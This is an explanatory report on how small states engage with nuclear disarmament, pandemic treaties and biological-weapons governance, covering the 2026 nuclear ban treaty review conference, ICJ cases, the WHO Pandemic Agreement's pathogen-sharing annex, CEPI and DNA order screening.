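The nuclear ban treaty's first article forbids parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, receive, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Parties also may not let another country station the weapons on their territory, or assist or encourage anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already bars almost all parties from having nuclear weapons, so the main additions are the bans on threats, hosting and assistance. A country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection would have to change its defence policy before it could join. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye would also have to send back the American bombs kept at their bases.

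A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join the nuclear ban treaty, or join first and destroy them on an agreed schedule. The parties have set a ten-year limit for that destruction, which can be extended. A state that hosts another country's weapons has 90 days to have them removed. The treaty text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the parties to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible elimination of a nuclear programme. The parties have not had to use these rules. Kawasaki Akira, a Japanese campaigner, wrote in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026) that they were still discussing which institutions and technologies could be used for verification.

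### The first review conference

The parties to the nuclear ban treaty met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 to review its first years. The treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. In a video message to the opening session, quoted in allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026), the UN Secretary-General urged the remaining countries to ratify. ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026) reports that 46 countries came as observers, none of them nuclear-armed.

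No NATO member attended, even as an observer. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands had all observed the first meeting of the parties in 2022, before they came under more pressure to stay away. Japan did not attend either, although survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings and the mayors of both cities did.

The conference adopted a declaration that challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. The parties also promised to condemn any nuclear threat, stigmatise any country's possession of nuclear weapons, and keep talking to the nuclear-armed states. The conference president, South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, said that the treaty's norms were already affecting those states.

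The main practical decision in the ban treaty was to help people harmed by nuclear weapons. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, mostly at sites chosen for being remote, according to *Addressing the legacy of nuclear weapons* (2024), a United Nations paper by Kazakhstan, Kiribati and the Marshall Islands. Article 6 of the treaty requires each party to help victims in its own jurisdiction and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Under Article 7, parties that are able to help should do so, and countries that used or tested nuclear weapons are responsible for helping. However, the countries that carried out the tests have not joined the treaty.

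Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did, have led work on a trust fund to pay for this. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to cooperate with and assist other states parties* reports that in December 2023 the parties asked for recommendations on a fund, to treat as a priority at their next meeting. The two countries surveyed governments, academics and affected communities. They then proposed to have the fund ready by mid-2026, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan and Kiribati Plan to Establish Fund for Nuclear Test Victims*.

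They missed that date, and the review conference postponed the fund again. It approved a voluntary, UN-managed programme to match the needs of affected communities with offers of help from governments, charities and others. Jiji Press reports that the parties also agreed to set up a special committee to work on the fund. Their next meeting is in November 2028, with Indonesia presiding. Until then, Kiribati will depend on voluntary help.

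*Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, argues that these duties to victims will be critical to how the treaty's success is judged. The 75 mostly poor and middle-income countries can certainly act on them without the nuclear powers. The duties also attract interest from outside the treaty. Kazakhstan and Kiribati persuaded the General Assembly to mandate a separate UN meeting on the subject, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *International Meeting on Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation* announced for April 2026. But helping victims of nuclear tests does little to prevent a war.

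Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), claimed at the conference that the meeting had already influenced two nuclear powers. WPXI reports that Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans the week before, and that France expanded its compensation law during the conference. The timing lends her claim some support, but veterans in Britain and Polynesians in France had campaigned on these issues for decades.

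### Does the ban make nuclear war less likely?

The treaty could lower the risk in a few ways. A leader might hesitate longer before using or threatening to use nuclear weapons if more of the world regarded them as illegitimate. A country hosting an ally's weapons might send them away, and one more legal barrier might deter a country tempted to build its own.

The last effect is probably small, because most of the parties had already promised twice not to build nuclear weapons, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in a nuclear-free zone. The ban does make it slower to go back on that promise, because a party has to give twelve months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No host country has sent any weapons away because of the ban, and since 2023 Belarus has let Russia station weapons on its territory.

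Supporters of the ban treaty consider its main purpose to be stigmatizing nuclear weapons. They point out that biological and chemical weapons became unacceptable with the help of treaties that did not at first include every country that had them. Their best recent evidence comes from 2022. In June, after Russia made nuclear threats over Ukraine, the parties to the treaty condemned "any and all nuclear threats". In November the leaders of the G20, which includes six nuclear-armed states, declared in Bali that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". ICAN sees the treaty's influence in that wording. But China and India had their own reasons to warn Russia, and either could have insisted on the sentence even without the treaty.

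Divestment is easier to observe. In January 2018, six months after the vote on the treaty, ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. Some other banks and funds have done the same. The treaty may have helped, because a fund manager can more easily refuse to invest in something that a treaty prohibits. Divestment has probably not slowed production, though, because companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman sell to governments on long contracts and have had no trouble finding other investors. By contrast, Singapore Technologies Engineering could stop making landmines because they were a tiny part of its business and few customers wanted them.

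Some critics worry that the ban treaty could distract from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has inspectors and 191 parties, or give countries somewhere to go if they leave it. Supporters reply that a ban is one way of carrying out its Article VI. VietnamPlus reports that members at the review conference again called their treaty a complement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test-ban treaty and the nuclear-free zones. The supporters have the stronger case so far, because no country has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the ban, and the disputes that have paralysed its review conferences would exist without the ban.

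A more serious objection is that the pressure falls mainly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby the Dutch parliament, picket a British submarine base or embarrass a German bank, but they can do very little in Russia or China and nothing in North Korea. If the ban led Germany to send back its American bombs while Russia kept its own in Belarus, Russia would gain without giving anything up. It might then be more willing to take risks, making war more likely. Supporters can answer that the treaty applies to everyone equally and that Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, has joined. But the 2022 declaration did not reassure the critics, because it condemned nuclear threats without naming Russia.

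Whether stigma reduces the risk also depends on whether nuclear deterrence works. Making the weapons harder to rely on could be dangerous if fear of retaliation has prevented a major war since 1945, but very valuable if the world has mostly been lucky, as the Petrov incident suggests. History provides little evidence either way, because the only nuclear war began when just one country had the weapons.

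The treaty has also not spread as its supporters hoped. In 2022 it passed 65 parties, roughly a third of all states, which is the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink would start to look for a cascade of others joining. Growth has slowed since then, with membership rising from 73 parties at the end of 2024 to 75 two years later. The landmine treaty had more than 140 parties by its first review conference in 2004. None of the parties to the ban owns nuclear warheads, and its effect on the chance of nuclear war has probably been close to zero so far. But it has cost little, and could be worth the expense if it makes states even slightly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons in a future crisis.

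### What voters think of the ban

The treaty can influence democracies only if their voters care about it. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons have tested how firmly people in two countries support it, and whether their governments can talk them out of it.

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022) reports a national survey experiment with 1,219 Americans. Everyone was given a description of the treaty, and random assignment determined whether they also saw a message against it, and which one. Some messages gave the US government's arguments that the ban would damage security or undermine existing institutions. Others said that particular groups opposed it. About 65% of those who saw no opposing message favoured the ban. The government's arguments lowered support, and so did some of the messages about group opposition.

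Their Japanese study, *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), had 1,333 participants and a similar design. About 75% supported joining the treaty, 17.7% opposed it and 7.3% were undecided. Neither policy arguments nor social pressure turned the public decisively against joining.

Japan also shows that public support for the treaty can have little effect. Its government has never signed the treaty and did not send observers to the review conference, and nuclear disarmament has not decided an election there. It is easy to support the treaty in a survey, where respondents aren't asked what they would give up to join. American voters presumably care even less about disarmament, and their support for the ban fell in the experiments when officials argued against it, as they certainly would in a real debate. The experiments also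 fit the critics' complaint about democracies, since a similar majority in China or North Korea could not vote on the matter.

### Failed talks with the nuclear powers

The ban treaty's review conference came at the end of a year in which agreements that included the nuclear powers did badly. New START had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each until it expired in February. The president of the General Assembly told the conference that the expiry left the two countries without binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

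In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without consensus. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts over four weeks and said he had tried to make everyone "equally unhappy". According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft removed or weakened the first draft's emphasis on the urgency of disarmament, its criticism of expanding arsenals, and its references to a successor to New START, a policy of no first use and human control over nuclear weapons.

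The 2026 review conference failed to adopt even the weakened draft. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. The last dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States said that it would have accepted the draft and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Iran replied that the United States and Israel, which both have nuclear weapons, had attacked it in February. The conference president never put the draft to a decision, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

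The ban treaty's members reached consensus in five days, but their task was easier because the states that would have objected were absent. Small states could take part in both conferences, and most did. The one in May would have failed even without the ban.

The failure does weaken the usual case against the ban, which is that disarmament should go step by step through talks with the nuclear powers. No such steps are under way. A critical article by IDN-InDepthNews quoted the American delegation's closing remark that the agreement was "called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". But Article VI of the treaty requires its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, and small states have tried to get the International Court of Justice to enforce it.

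### The 1996 advisory opinion

Pacific countries had used the court against nuclear weapons before. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric tests in Polynesia. The court ordered France to stop causing fallout on their territory while it considered the case. France ignored the order and tested again that year and the next, but then announced that its future tests would be underground. The case was probably one reason for this change, along with protests and trade boycotts. In December 1974 the judges decided by 9 votes to 6 that France's promise was legally binding and left them nothing to rule on. France went on testing underground for another 21 years.

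A more ambitious attempt began in 1987, when Harold Evans, a retired magistrate in Christchurch, wrote to governments asking them to seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on whether nuclear weapons were legal. Campaigners in New Zealand and elsewhere took up the idea. The World Health Organization requested an opinion in 1993, but the judges refused to give one, by 11 votes to 3, because the legality of a weapon was outside the organisation's responsibilities. The General Assembly, which did have the authority to ask, made its own request in 1994.

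The court gave its opinion on 8 July 1996. The judges found by 11 to 3 that no treaty or custom banned nuclear weapons completely. They split 7 to 7 on the central question, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote. The court held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would "generally" break the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this would also be true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters voted against this conclusion because they thought the weapons were illegal in all circumstances, so ten of the fourteen judges considered their use at least generally unlawful.

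Nuclear powers could accept this, since they say they would use the weapons only in such an extreme case. The judges also went beyond the question, finding unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" talks on nuclear disarmament. Disarmament campaigners took this as a stricter duty than Article VI, which requires only that states negotiate. Malaysia used the finding as the basis for a yearly General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, but the nuclear powers did not start any.

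### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. The largest, in 1954, had about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb and spread fallout over inhabited islands. On 24 April 2014 the country, which then had just over 50,000 people, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Its lawyers relied on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty against the states that belonged to the treaty. Against the others, they argued that the duty to negotiate disarmament had become customary law.

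Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six could be sued only if they agreed, and none did. The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in an American court and lost, because the court held that judges could not enforce Article VI against their own government.

On 5 October 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether anyone had broken the law. The court can hear a case only if the two sides already have a dispute. The majority said a dispute exists only if the country being sued knew, or could not have been unaware, that the other side opposed its conduct. The Marshall Islands had told a humanitarian conference in Mexico in February 2014 that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority thought this statement was too general because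 it did not name a country or say what that country had done wrong.

India and Pakistan each won by 9 votes to 7. The judges split 8 to 8 over the United Kingdom, and the president, Ronny Abraham, broke the tie in its favour with his casting vote. Several dissenters complained that the majority had invented a new requirement, and that a dispute clearly existed once the two sides began arguing in court.

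A formal letter to each government before filing might have been enough to meet the requirement, but not necessarily to win the case. India had voted for resolutions calling for disarmament talks, and the United Kingdom could have argued that it could not negotiate alone. A judgment against either would have been binding, but only the Security Council, where the United Kingdom has a veto, could have enforced it.

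The Marshall Islands signed the Treaty of Rarotonga in March 2025, nearly forty years after it opened. It voted for the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 but had not joined it by 2025. One of its objections is that Article 6 would make it responsible for cleaning up after American tests. It also could not easily take the United Kingdom back to court. In February 2017, four months after narrowly winning the case, the United Kingdom changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction to exclude any case about nuclear disarmament unless the United States, Russia, China and France have also agreed to let the court hear it.

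## Pandemic agreements and shared preparedness

Small states have more to bargain with over disease than over warheads, because the next pandemic might start in one of them. The United Kingdom lost little by blocking the Marshall Islands' court case, but it would take a greater risk by ignoring a small country's health ministry. Small states have helped to negotiate a pandemic treaty and to set up a large vaccine fund. Most of this work deals with natural outbreaks, though, which are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

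### What one country's failure costs the others

Disease surveillance is the routine testing and reporting that lets a health ministry notice an unusual illness. China had its first known cases of SARS in November 2002 but did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS killed nearly 800 people, and the economists Jong-Wha Lee and Warwick McKibbin estimated that it cost the world economy around $40 billion in 2003. Reporting the outbreak in December 2002 would have cost China far less.

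Some countries miss outbreaks because they lack laboratories. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a child in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until March 2014. By then it was spreading into Liberia and Sierra Leone, two small states where most of the 11,000 deaths later occurred.

Careless laboratory work can also start outbreaks. In 2003 a student in Singapore caught SARS from a contaminated sample, though he did not pass it on. The following year two researchers in Beijing caught it at work, and the virus spread to seven other people and killed one. A much larger accident may have happened in 1977, when an influenza strain almost identical to one from the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

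This is roughly what Barrett means by a weakest link, and it gives rich countries a self-interested reason to pay for laboratories in poor ones.

### What small states have to trade

A vaccine developer needs a sample of a new pathogen or its genetic sequence, and the country where the pathogen appears usually has both first. Indonesia used this as leverage in 2007, when it stopped giving the WHO samples of avian flu after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesia expected it couldn't afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a framework for influenza under which manufacturers that receive samples promise vaccines or other help in return.

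A small country can be the first to detect a new disease or variant. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana, a country of about 2.5 million people, identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19. Within days, other governments banned flights from southern Africa, which gave the next country to find a new variant a reason not to report it.

Small countries can offer data and trial sites too. Israel has electronic health records for nearly everyone, and in January 2021 it agreed to send Pfizer weekly data on its vaccination campaign. In return it got doses early, though it also paid a high price for them. Gabon and Switzerland hosted some of the first safety trials of the Ebola vaccine that later proved effective in Guinea. Every small state also has a vote in the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO members, which can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority.

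A small country has little bargaining power if it offers its pathogen samples alone. If the next pandemic were equally likely to start with any person on Earth, a country of 5 million would have about a 1 in 1,640 chance of being the source. Africa, with around 18% of the world's people, would have around an 18% chance, so a small African state can expect a much better deal if it offers its samples jointly with its neighbours.

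### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO members decided in late 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and settled the text in April 2025. It is the second agreement of its kind in the organisation's history, after the tobacco treaty of 2003, according to BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*. The last dispute was about technology transfer, or helping manufacturers elsewhere to make the same vaccines and drugs. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a final session of over 24 hours in which some countries insisted that such help be strictly voluntary and others wanted firmer obligations. The first group mostly won, as the resolution and text that WHO (2025) published refer to transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken".

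Slovakia, a country of 5.4 million, demanded a vote on the agreement, which the Assembly would probably have passed without one. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, opposed the agreement, and his adviser on Covid-19 was a prominent critic of the vaccines. On 19 May 2025 a committee of all the members approved the text by 124 votes to 0. Slovakia and ten other countries abstained, including Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Israel, Russia and Iran. The Assembly formally adopted it the next day. Slovakia could have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule, but here it only forced a vote.

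The agreement mostly obliges its parties to plan and cooperate. Each must have pandemic prevention and detection plans that cover laboratory safety and security, and diseases that pass from animals to people, but only "subject to the availability of resources" and in light of its own circumstances. The agreement also directs governments to set policies on fair access to pandemic products whose development they fund, and says they should avoid stockpiling far more than they need (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). A committee will review parties' progress, but it must be "non-punitive". Two parties can take a dispute to arbitration only if both agree, and any party can leave after two years by giving a year's notice.

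Under Article 22, the treaty gives the WHO no authority to order lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans, although opponents in several countries claimed that it would let the organisation impose lockdowns.

No country can sign the Pandemic Agreement yet. Negotiators could not agree on how to share pathogens and vaccines, so they left the details to an annex, and the agreement opens for signature only once the World Health Assembly has adopted that annex. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) notes that this arrangement is unusual in international law. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The tobacco treaty needed 40 and took 21 months to enter into force. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and the Pandemic Agreement takes as long as the tobacco treaty did, it will enter into force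 in early 2029.

### What a country of 5 million would receive

The annex will set up a pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Participating manufacturers would sign contracts with the WHO, and in a pandemic emergency each would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they are produced. Each would donate at least 10% of its production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at "affordable prices". The WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

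Drug companies made about 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. If they made 10 billion doses of a two-dose vaccine in the first year of another pandemic, and every manufacturer took part, the WHO would get 2 billion doses. If those were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, a country of 5 million would receive 1.22 million doses, enough for 610,000 people, or about 12% of its population.

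If manufacturers make *V* doses, companies in the system make a fraction *p* of them, and the WHO receives 20% of those companies' doses, its share is 0.2*pV* doses. Divided equally among *E* people in eligible countries who each need *d* doses, this share can cover a fraction 0.2*pV*/(*dE*) of them. That fraction is the same for a country of any size and depends mostly on how many companies sign and how many countries are eligible.

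| Companies taking part | Countries eligible | Doses for a country of 5 million | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 1.22 million | 610,000 (12%) |
| All | Poorer half of the world's people | 2.44 million | 1.22 million (24%) |
| Those making half the doses | All | 610,000 | 305,000 (6%) |
| Those making half the doses | Poorer half of the world's people | 1.22 million | 610,000 (12%) |

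At least half of these doses would be free. A poor country would get more than the table shows if the WHO judged its need to be greater. A rich country such as Norway might get none and have to buy its own, as it did in 2021 through the European Union's joint purchases.

Most of those doses would also arrive late. If companies made only 500 million doses in the first three months and every company took part, a country of 5 million people would get about 61,000 under equal sharing. In a poor country, that would probably be enough for the doctors and nurses, which would help a lot, but nearly everyone else would have to wait.

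During Covid-19, poorer countries relied on COVAX, a scheme that bought vaccines for them. It aimed to deliver about 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered only about 900 million, partly because rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply. Contracts signed before a pandemic would avoid this problem, but they would not prevent export bans, because a contract between the WHO and a company does not oblige the government of the country where the vaccine is made to allow exports. In March 2021 India restricted vaccine exports to protect its own people, and COVAX lost its largest supplier.

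### The dispute over the annex

Negotiators missed the May 2026 Assembly deadline for finishing the annex, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they asked for up to another year.

WHO member states disagree about pathogen access and benefit sharing mainly because of genetic sequences. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the sequence, without needing a sample of the virus. If a company can download a sequence anonymously, it doesn't need to sign a contract with the WHO, and the country that supplied the sequence may get nothing. Developed countries want to allow anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

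In December 2025, African countries and the Group for Equity, a coalition of developing countries from several regions, made a joint statement on behalf of 80 countries (South Centre, *SouthNews No. 544, 1 December 2025*, 2025). They wanted fast access to vaccines to count for as much as fast access to pathogens. In July 2026, African countries united around a "federated" model for sharing pathogens, while the European Union, supported by other rich countries, proposed a competing "hybrid" model (Cullinan, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, 2026).

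Under the federated model, samples and data stay in the country or region they came from. A user registers once with a central catalogue, which passes each request to whoever holds the data. The analysis runs where the data is held, and only the results leave. Manufacturers must first accept the holder's terms and sign a contract with the WHO. The hybrid model also has binding obligations, but they depend on the type of user and whether there is an emergency. Under it, countries could keep sharing sequences through other databases.

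Cullinan (2026) sets out the main objections in *Pandemic Talks*. The European Union and others think the federated model could slow research. Its supporters reply that a similar European network for genomic data answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a campaign group, says the hybrid model breaks the promise in Article 12 of the agreement because companies could get what they need without sharing anything in return.

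Both objections seem right. Half an hour would not matter in an outbreak, but a government that held the only copy of the data could refuse access or add new terms when the data was needed most. And a company that can get the same sequence free elsewhere has little reason to give away a tenth of its vaccines.

Another campaign group, Knowledge Ecology International, proposes that governments let a company sell pandemic products only if it has a contract with the WHO, wherever it got its data. Scientists could then share genetic sequences freely without letting companies escape the obligation. But to enforce the rule, a government would have to threaten to keep a vaccine from its own citizens during a pandemic, and few would carry out the threat.

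Small states are on both sides, since Denmark negotiates as part of the European Union and Botswana with the African bloc. The blocs are not always united. *Are pandemic treaty negotiations dividing the Africa group?* (Ravelo, 2024) reported that a few African countries moved towards the European position on pathogen sharing in 2024. The United States is also negotiating with African governments one at a time. Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* (2025) describes proposed deals in which a country would share its pathogen information in exchange for health aid. Several of these countries need that aid for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. If enough of them accept, American companies will be able to get African pathogens without joining the WHO's system.

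The talks are moving slowly. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). At the November round, Algeria said on behalf of the African countries that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not win their trust. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

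That round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 Assembly as the new target.

### The Health Regulations and the American withdrawal

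Until the agreement enters into force, the main law on pandemics is the International Health Regulations, which have 196 parties. A country must tell the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international health emergency. The WHO cannot punish a country that fails to do so, but it can ask about reports from other sources.

In June 2024 the Assembly amended the regulations to create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which would also trigger the 20% share under the Pandemic Agreement. The amendments also set up a committee to help countries carry out the rules and a mechanism to find money for poorer countries. Because they bind every party that doesn't opt out, the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, about 15 months after adoption, when the Pandemic Agreement had not yet opened for signature.

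In 2022 the Assembly shortened the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10. New Zealand rejected this change after the populist New Zealand First party, as a condition of joining the government in late 2023, required the country to hold back until it had applied a "national interest test". Iran, the Netherlands and Slovakia also rejected it. The shorter period took effect for everyone else, while New Zealand got until March 2026 to consider the 2024 amendments, eight months longer than most. Its caution did little harm to anyone, because under an opt-out rule a small state that holds back does not stop amendments from taking effect elsewhere.

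The United States also rejected the 2024 amendments, but its departure from the WHO matters far more. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The United States had been the largest donor, providing roughly a sixth of the WHO's income. The remaining members raised their compulsory contributions by 20% but still cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

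The Pandemic Agreement will not bind the United States, home to Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. Those companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, and might, to get samples or to keep selling in countries that require such contracts. If they don't sign, the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the upper ones.

### Norway and the vaccine fund

A small state can also pool money with others, which does not require every government to agree. When Ebola broke out in West Africa, a promising vaccine had sat in a Canadian laboratory for about a decade because no company expected to make money from it. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for such vaccines before an epidemic. It started work in January 2017, with headquarters in Oslo.

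Norway promised about $120 million over five years, out of CEPI's first $460 million. Japan promised about $125 million but has some 24 times as many people, so Norwegians paid around $23 each and the Japanese about $1. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would have predicted that Norway, as the smaller country, would free ride and pay less per person. Norway is rich and gives a lot of aid, so it may care more about foreigners, but it also got CEPI's headquarters, the first chief executive and a reputation in global health.

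CEPI was useful when Covid-19 arrived. It had been paying Oxford University since 2018 to develop a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and Oxford used the same technology for its Covid-19 vaccine. CEPI announced its first three Covid-19 projects on 23 January 2020, when there were fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases. It later committed nearly $400 million each to the Oxford vaccine, made by AstraZeneca, and one from Novavax. AstraZeneca and its partners supplied over three billion doses, many to poorer countries. Britain and the United States also funded the Oxford vaccine, so it would probably have existed without CEPI, though perhaps somewhat later and with fewer doses reserved for COVAX.

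CEPI has made less progress against the other diseases it set out to prevent. It helped fund the first licensed vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. American regulators approved the vaccine in 2023 but suspended its licence in 2025 because of side effects. There is still no licensed vaccine for Lassa fever, Nipah or MERS.

CEPI now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen, compared with about 326 days for Covid-19. In 2022 it asked for $3.5 billion over five years to work towards this. A conference in London raised about $1.5 billion, less than half of the request, even though governments had just been through a pandemic that cost the world trillions.

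### Costa Rica's technology pool

Costa Rica has about 5 million people. In March 2020 its president, Carlos Alvarado, asked the WHO to create a pool of patents, data and manufacturing methods that any competent factory could use to make Covid-19 products. The WHO opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool two months later, and about 40 countries eventually backed it.

The large vaccine companies stayed out. Pfizer's chief executive called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous". Pfizer sold about $37 billion of its vaccine in 2021, far more than the pool could have offered. Supporters could not force companies to join, because most of the large ones are based in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, which did not back the scheme. A patent licence would not have been enough either, because making a new type of vaccine takes training that only its developer can provide.

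The pool did get some licences from public laboratories, including those for a Spanish antibody test and several technologies from the US National Institutes of Health. The Taiwanese company Medigen offered the pool its first vaccine in August 2023, three months after the WHO had declared the emergency over.

Companies will share when it costs them little. In late 2021 Merck and Pfizer licensed their Covid-19 pills to the Medicines Patent Pool, which predates Costa Rica's pool, on terms that let cheaper manufacturers supply about 100 mostly poorer countries while the companies kept the rich markets. CEPI had more influence than Costa Rica's pool because it paid developers while they still needed money and wrote conditions into the contracts. By the time Costa Rica made its request, governments were competing to give the same companies billions with few conditions.

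### Biological weapons

None of these arrangements would do much to stop a government or a group from making a pathogen on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and has nearly 190 parties, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. But it has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff, while the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban has around 500 staff.

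The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Outsiders became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody could force an inspection.

Members negotiated a system of declarations and visits from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it. The Americans argued that inspectors would learn companies' secrets without catching cheats. Compliance is harder to check than for nuclear weapons, because a plant that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, and a country can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a small sample. Supporters reply that inspections can be useful without catching every violation, since a programme that has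 to hide from visitors will be smaller and slower. That seems plausible for a programme on the Soviet scale but much less so for one run by a few people in one room.

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including by looking again at verification. The group needs consensus to act. In December 2024 it came close to creating two permanent bodies, one to advise on science and one to help poorer members, but Russia objected. In September 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute was still holding discussions on how scientific advice could work (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). Members had wanted the group to finish by the end of 2025, but its final deadline is the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

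Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures under the convention must also cover threats that AI makes possible and attacks on farming and equipment. Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, in *How to save the world*, think the taboo against biological weapons has held up fairly well and worry more about risky research outside the military.

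Small states have found some useful work that does not need Russia's consent. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, and those experts need laboratories whose results other governments will believe. Since 2015, Switzerland has brought together laboratories from many countries at Spiez to compare methods and practise. A government may hesitate to attack if it expects investigators to identify it as the attacker, though this work does not itself prevent an attack.

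### Screening DNA orders

A person who wants to build a virus without a sample needs its genetic material, and dozens of companies make DNA to order. In 2017, Canadian scientists announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

Responsible companies screen orders for synthetic DNA in two steps. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the sequence. Members of an industry group founded in 2009 have promised to do this, and the group says they have about 80% of the market. Most countries don't legally require screening.

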